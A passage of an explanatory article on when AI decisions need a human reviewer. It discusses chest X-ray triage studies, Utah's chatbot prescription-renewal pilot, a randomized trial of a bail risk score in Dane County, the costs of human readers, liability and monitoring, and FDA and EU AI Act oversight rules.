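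The Radiological Society of North America describes a later Danish study of 1,961 patients that tested how many normal X-rays AI could clear without making more errors than radiologists. The researchers used a commercial tool outside its approved purpose and set its cut-off themselves. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Analysis Shows Promise in Clinical Practice* reports that the tool missed no more critical findings than the radiologists. These studies compared AI with ordinary radiology reports, not with radiologists who could see the AI's output. They support letting software clear some X-rays, but they don't establish that this is better than having AI assist radiologists.

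### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions. A 2024 state law allows officials to temporarily waive specific rules so that companies can test AI. Patients with chronic conditions tell Doctronic's chatbot about their medicines and health, and it either renews the prescription or passes the request to a physician.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

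1. A physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. A physician reviews each renewal soon after the chatbot issues it.
3. Physicians check a random sample.

The chatbot can renew an existing prescription for up to 90 days. It can't start or change a treatment or handle controlled drugs, such as opioids. It must hand off any case that is complex, falls outside its guidelines or involves conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician.

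Phase one comes closer than either of the other systems to comparing AI alone with an assisted reader, because a physician sees the AI's decision and can override it. Disagreements also go to a further review, which could show whether the physician or the AI was right. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) calls for monthly agreement rates, which don't show whether the overrides reduce errors. A physician who overrides the AI on 10 of 1,000 renewals agrees with it 99% of the time, however many of those overrides are right. If 8 are right, the physician prevents a net 6 errors, but if only 3 are right, the physician adds a net 4.

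Doctronic claims that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). A physician who sees the AI's answer first may agree too readily, which would make the system look safer than it is.

The number of cases reviewed also matters, because a small sample can catch common mistakes but will often miss rare ones. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and that the programme covers about 190 medicines. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a review of 250 has a 78% chance of finding none. A perfect record over 250 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1.2%.

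In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the pilot to stop. The board warned that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). A safety review could miss this harm because a single renewal of a second-best drug is rarely dangerous. The state replied that patients must still see a physician at regular intervals, and it refused to suspend the pilot because physicians were still approving every renewal.

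The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examines whether to require that the chatbot have access to the patient's existing health record. It weighs the benefits of access against how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. If a busy physician renews from a short request, less contextual information is lost by removing the physician than would be lost in an ordinary consultation.

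News reports in July described the chatbot as renewing prescriptions "without a doctor", but on April 21 the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement lasts 12 months and requires a final report, including any harm to patients, within 30 days of its end. Utah has also approved other pilots. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes one from Nolla Health that lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, then reviews those for the next 500 daily, after the AI has issued them. Nolla says clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, so physicians might disagree with up to 20 of those 500 after patients have received them, which may be acceptable for an acne cream. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens,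 2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators.

### A risk score for bail decisions

Assistance failed and automation looked no better in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a promise to return (a signature bond) or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history, scores the risk that the person will miss court or be arrested again. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

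Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed their own randomized trial of this score in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). They randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so its results are provisional.

Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it from about 70% of cases to about 75%. It did not significantly change how often they made a wrong decision, either by releasing someone who was then arrested again or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again if released.

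### Estimating what AI alone would have done

The researchers could not observe the second kind of error directly, because when a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

The researchers can still compare assisted and unassisted judges because random assignment should give both groups of cases the same share of people who wouldn't be arrested again. If assisted judges correctly release 2 more of these people per 100 cases, they must require unnecessary bail from 2 fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the change in unnecessary bail without knowing how common it is.

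The score never decided a case alone, so measuring how well it would do so requires another method. The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the following counts for judges who didn't see the recommendation.

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge requires cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Where the judge and the score agree, they make the same errors, so only the other 284 cases matter. In 195 of these, the judge released the person and the outcome is known. Let *r* be the number arrested again. The score was right about those *r* people, and the judge was right about the other 195 − *r*. In the remaining 89 cases the outcome is unknown. At one extreme, all 89 would have been arrested again and the judge was right every time. At the other, none would have been and the score was right every time. So:

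extra errors by the score = 195 − 2*r*, plus or minus 89

If *r* were 45, the score would make between 16 and 194 more errors than the judge, so the judge would be better whatever the missing outcomes were. If *r* were 60, the score could make anywhere from 14 fewer errors to 164 more, so the data wouldn't be enough to tell which was better.

Random assignment narrows this range. When the score favoured release, judges who saw the recommendation required cash in 11% of cases, compared with 15% for judges who didn't see it. We can therefore learn something from outcomes in the first group about people whom judges in the second group would have held.

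Ben-Michael and colleagues used a fuller version of this method and found that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than judges' decisions did. For new arrests, judges were clearly better if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again. When the two errors were weighted about equally, the overall comparison was unclear. The score alone was never clearly better, even when the researchers counted one error as 100 times as bad as the other. Decisions by Llama 3, an open language model given the same information, were also harsher than the judges'.

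The score did not improve judges' decisions, and they overrode it in a quarter of cases. The overrides were not clearly to blame, because following the score more closely would have brought the judges' decisions nearer to those of a harsher system. Failed assistance is evidence for automation only if AI alone does better, and here it didn't. Redesign also offered little, since showing the recommendation only for people with several high scores would have reduced errors by about one percentage point.

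These results depend on what counts as an error. The study judges each decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond, and it leaves out the harm of time in jail. Other tools may do better, though *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the wider research, finds that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One exception is an earlier trial described by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A simple risk tool combined with telephone reminders raised the share of people released without bail from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates. The reminders may explain part of that success.

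### What each mistake costs

Keeping a person who lowers accuracy harms a small share of patients. In the example used throughout, the reader reduces the number of right answers from 90 to 86 out of 100. Even a reader who does no harm has less time for other work. In the British X-ray study, radiologists would have had to read 9,821 X-rays to catch the 15 significant findings that ChestLink missed, or about 655 for each finding. At two minutes per X-ray, that is 22 hours per finding. The time is well spent if the finding is an early lung cancer, unless radiologists would have found more cancers by spending those hours on X-rays waiting to be read.

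When software replaces a physician who should have stayed, every clinic that uses it can also make the same mistake on the same day, whereas physicians usually make different mistakes. A faulty update, a new camera or a disease missing from the training data could cause this. Tests on past cases are little help in predicting failures that have never happened before.

The worked example shows how common such failures must be to justify a reader on every case. In normal times, the reader lowers the number of right answers by 4 per 100 cases. Suppose that during a failure the AI's accuracy drops to 60% and the reader raises it to 80%, adding 20 right answers per 100 cases. Keeping the reader then increases the total number of right answers only if the AI is failing more than 4/24, or about 17%, of the time. If errors during a failure are ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 4/204, or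 about 2%.

The result depends on how quickly monitoring catches a failure. A failure that happens once a year and lasts a week takes up 1.9% of the time, just under the second threshold. If nobody notices it for two months, it takes up about 16%, and the reader is well worth keeping. The example also assumes that the reader halves the AI's errors during a failure, from 40 per 100 cases to 20, which may be optimistic given automation bias and loss of skill.

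Wrongly keeping human readers is easier to discover than wrongly removing them. While people decide, a hospital can record the AI's answer on every case at almost no cost and keep comparing it with theirs. Once the AI decides alone, the hospital has to pay people to judge cases again to make that comparison. This is a good reason to keep readers at first and collect the comparison, as phase one in Utah could do, but not to keep them indefinitely without looking at the results.

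### Liability, appeals and monitoring

A person who signs off on each decision usually carries some of the blame for errors. The maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This arrangement makes sense for this test because a family doctor who can't read the photograph can't check the result. It also gives the company a financial reason to find its own errors. In Utah, Doctronic is responsible for monitoring its system, and the agreement leaves patients free to sue.

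A right of appeal helps with only some errors. A patient whose renewal the chatbot refuses knows about the decision and can ask for a physician. Someone the eye test wrongly flags gets a specialist examination, which serves as an automatic appeal. But a patient the test wrongly clears, or whose X-ray ChestLink wrongly labels normal, has no reason to complain until symptoms appear, so the system's operator has to look for these errors.

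Monitoring after release also runs into the selective labels problem, because most of the AI's misses go unobserved if nobody examines the patients it clears. ChestLink gives hospitals daily summaries of its reports, which can show a sudden change in the number of X-rays it clears but not whether those X-rays were normal. To estimate misses, a hospital has to link the reports to later diagnoses or have people read a random sample of the X-rays.

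### What the FDA and the EU require

The FDA has no general rule that a person must review an AI's output. It authorizes medical devices for particular uses, and it authorized the eye test for use without a human reader. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but only if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Removing the professional therefore makes FDA oversight more likely.

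Utah's pilots raise legal questions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether the acne system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the pilot began. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI does not change the law.

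Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. These systems include many medical devices and some tools for courts and police. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how people use it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

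These duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

A hospital could probably satisfy Article 14 by having a radiologist audit ChestLink's reports, with the power to correct them and switch the system off. It could also comply by having a radiologist check every X-ray, even if those checks made the reports less accurate. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the AI, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether their overrides are right.
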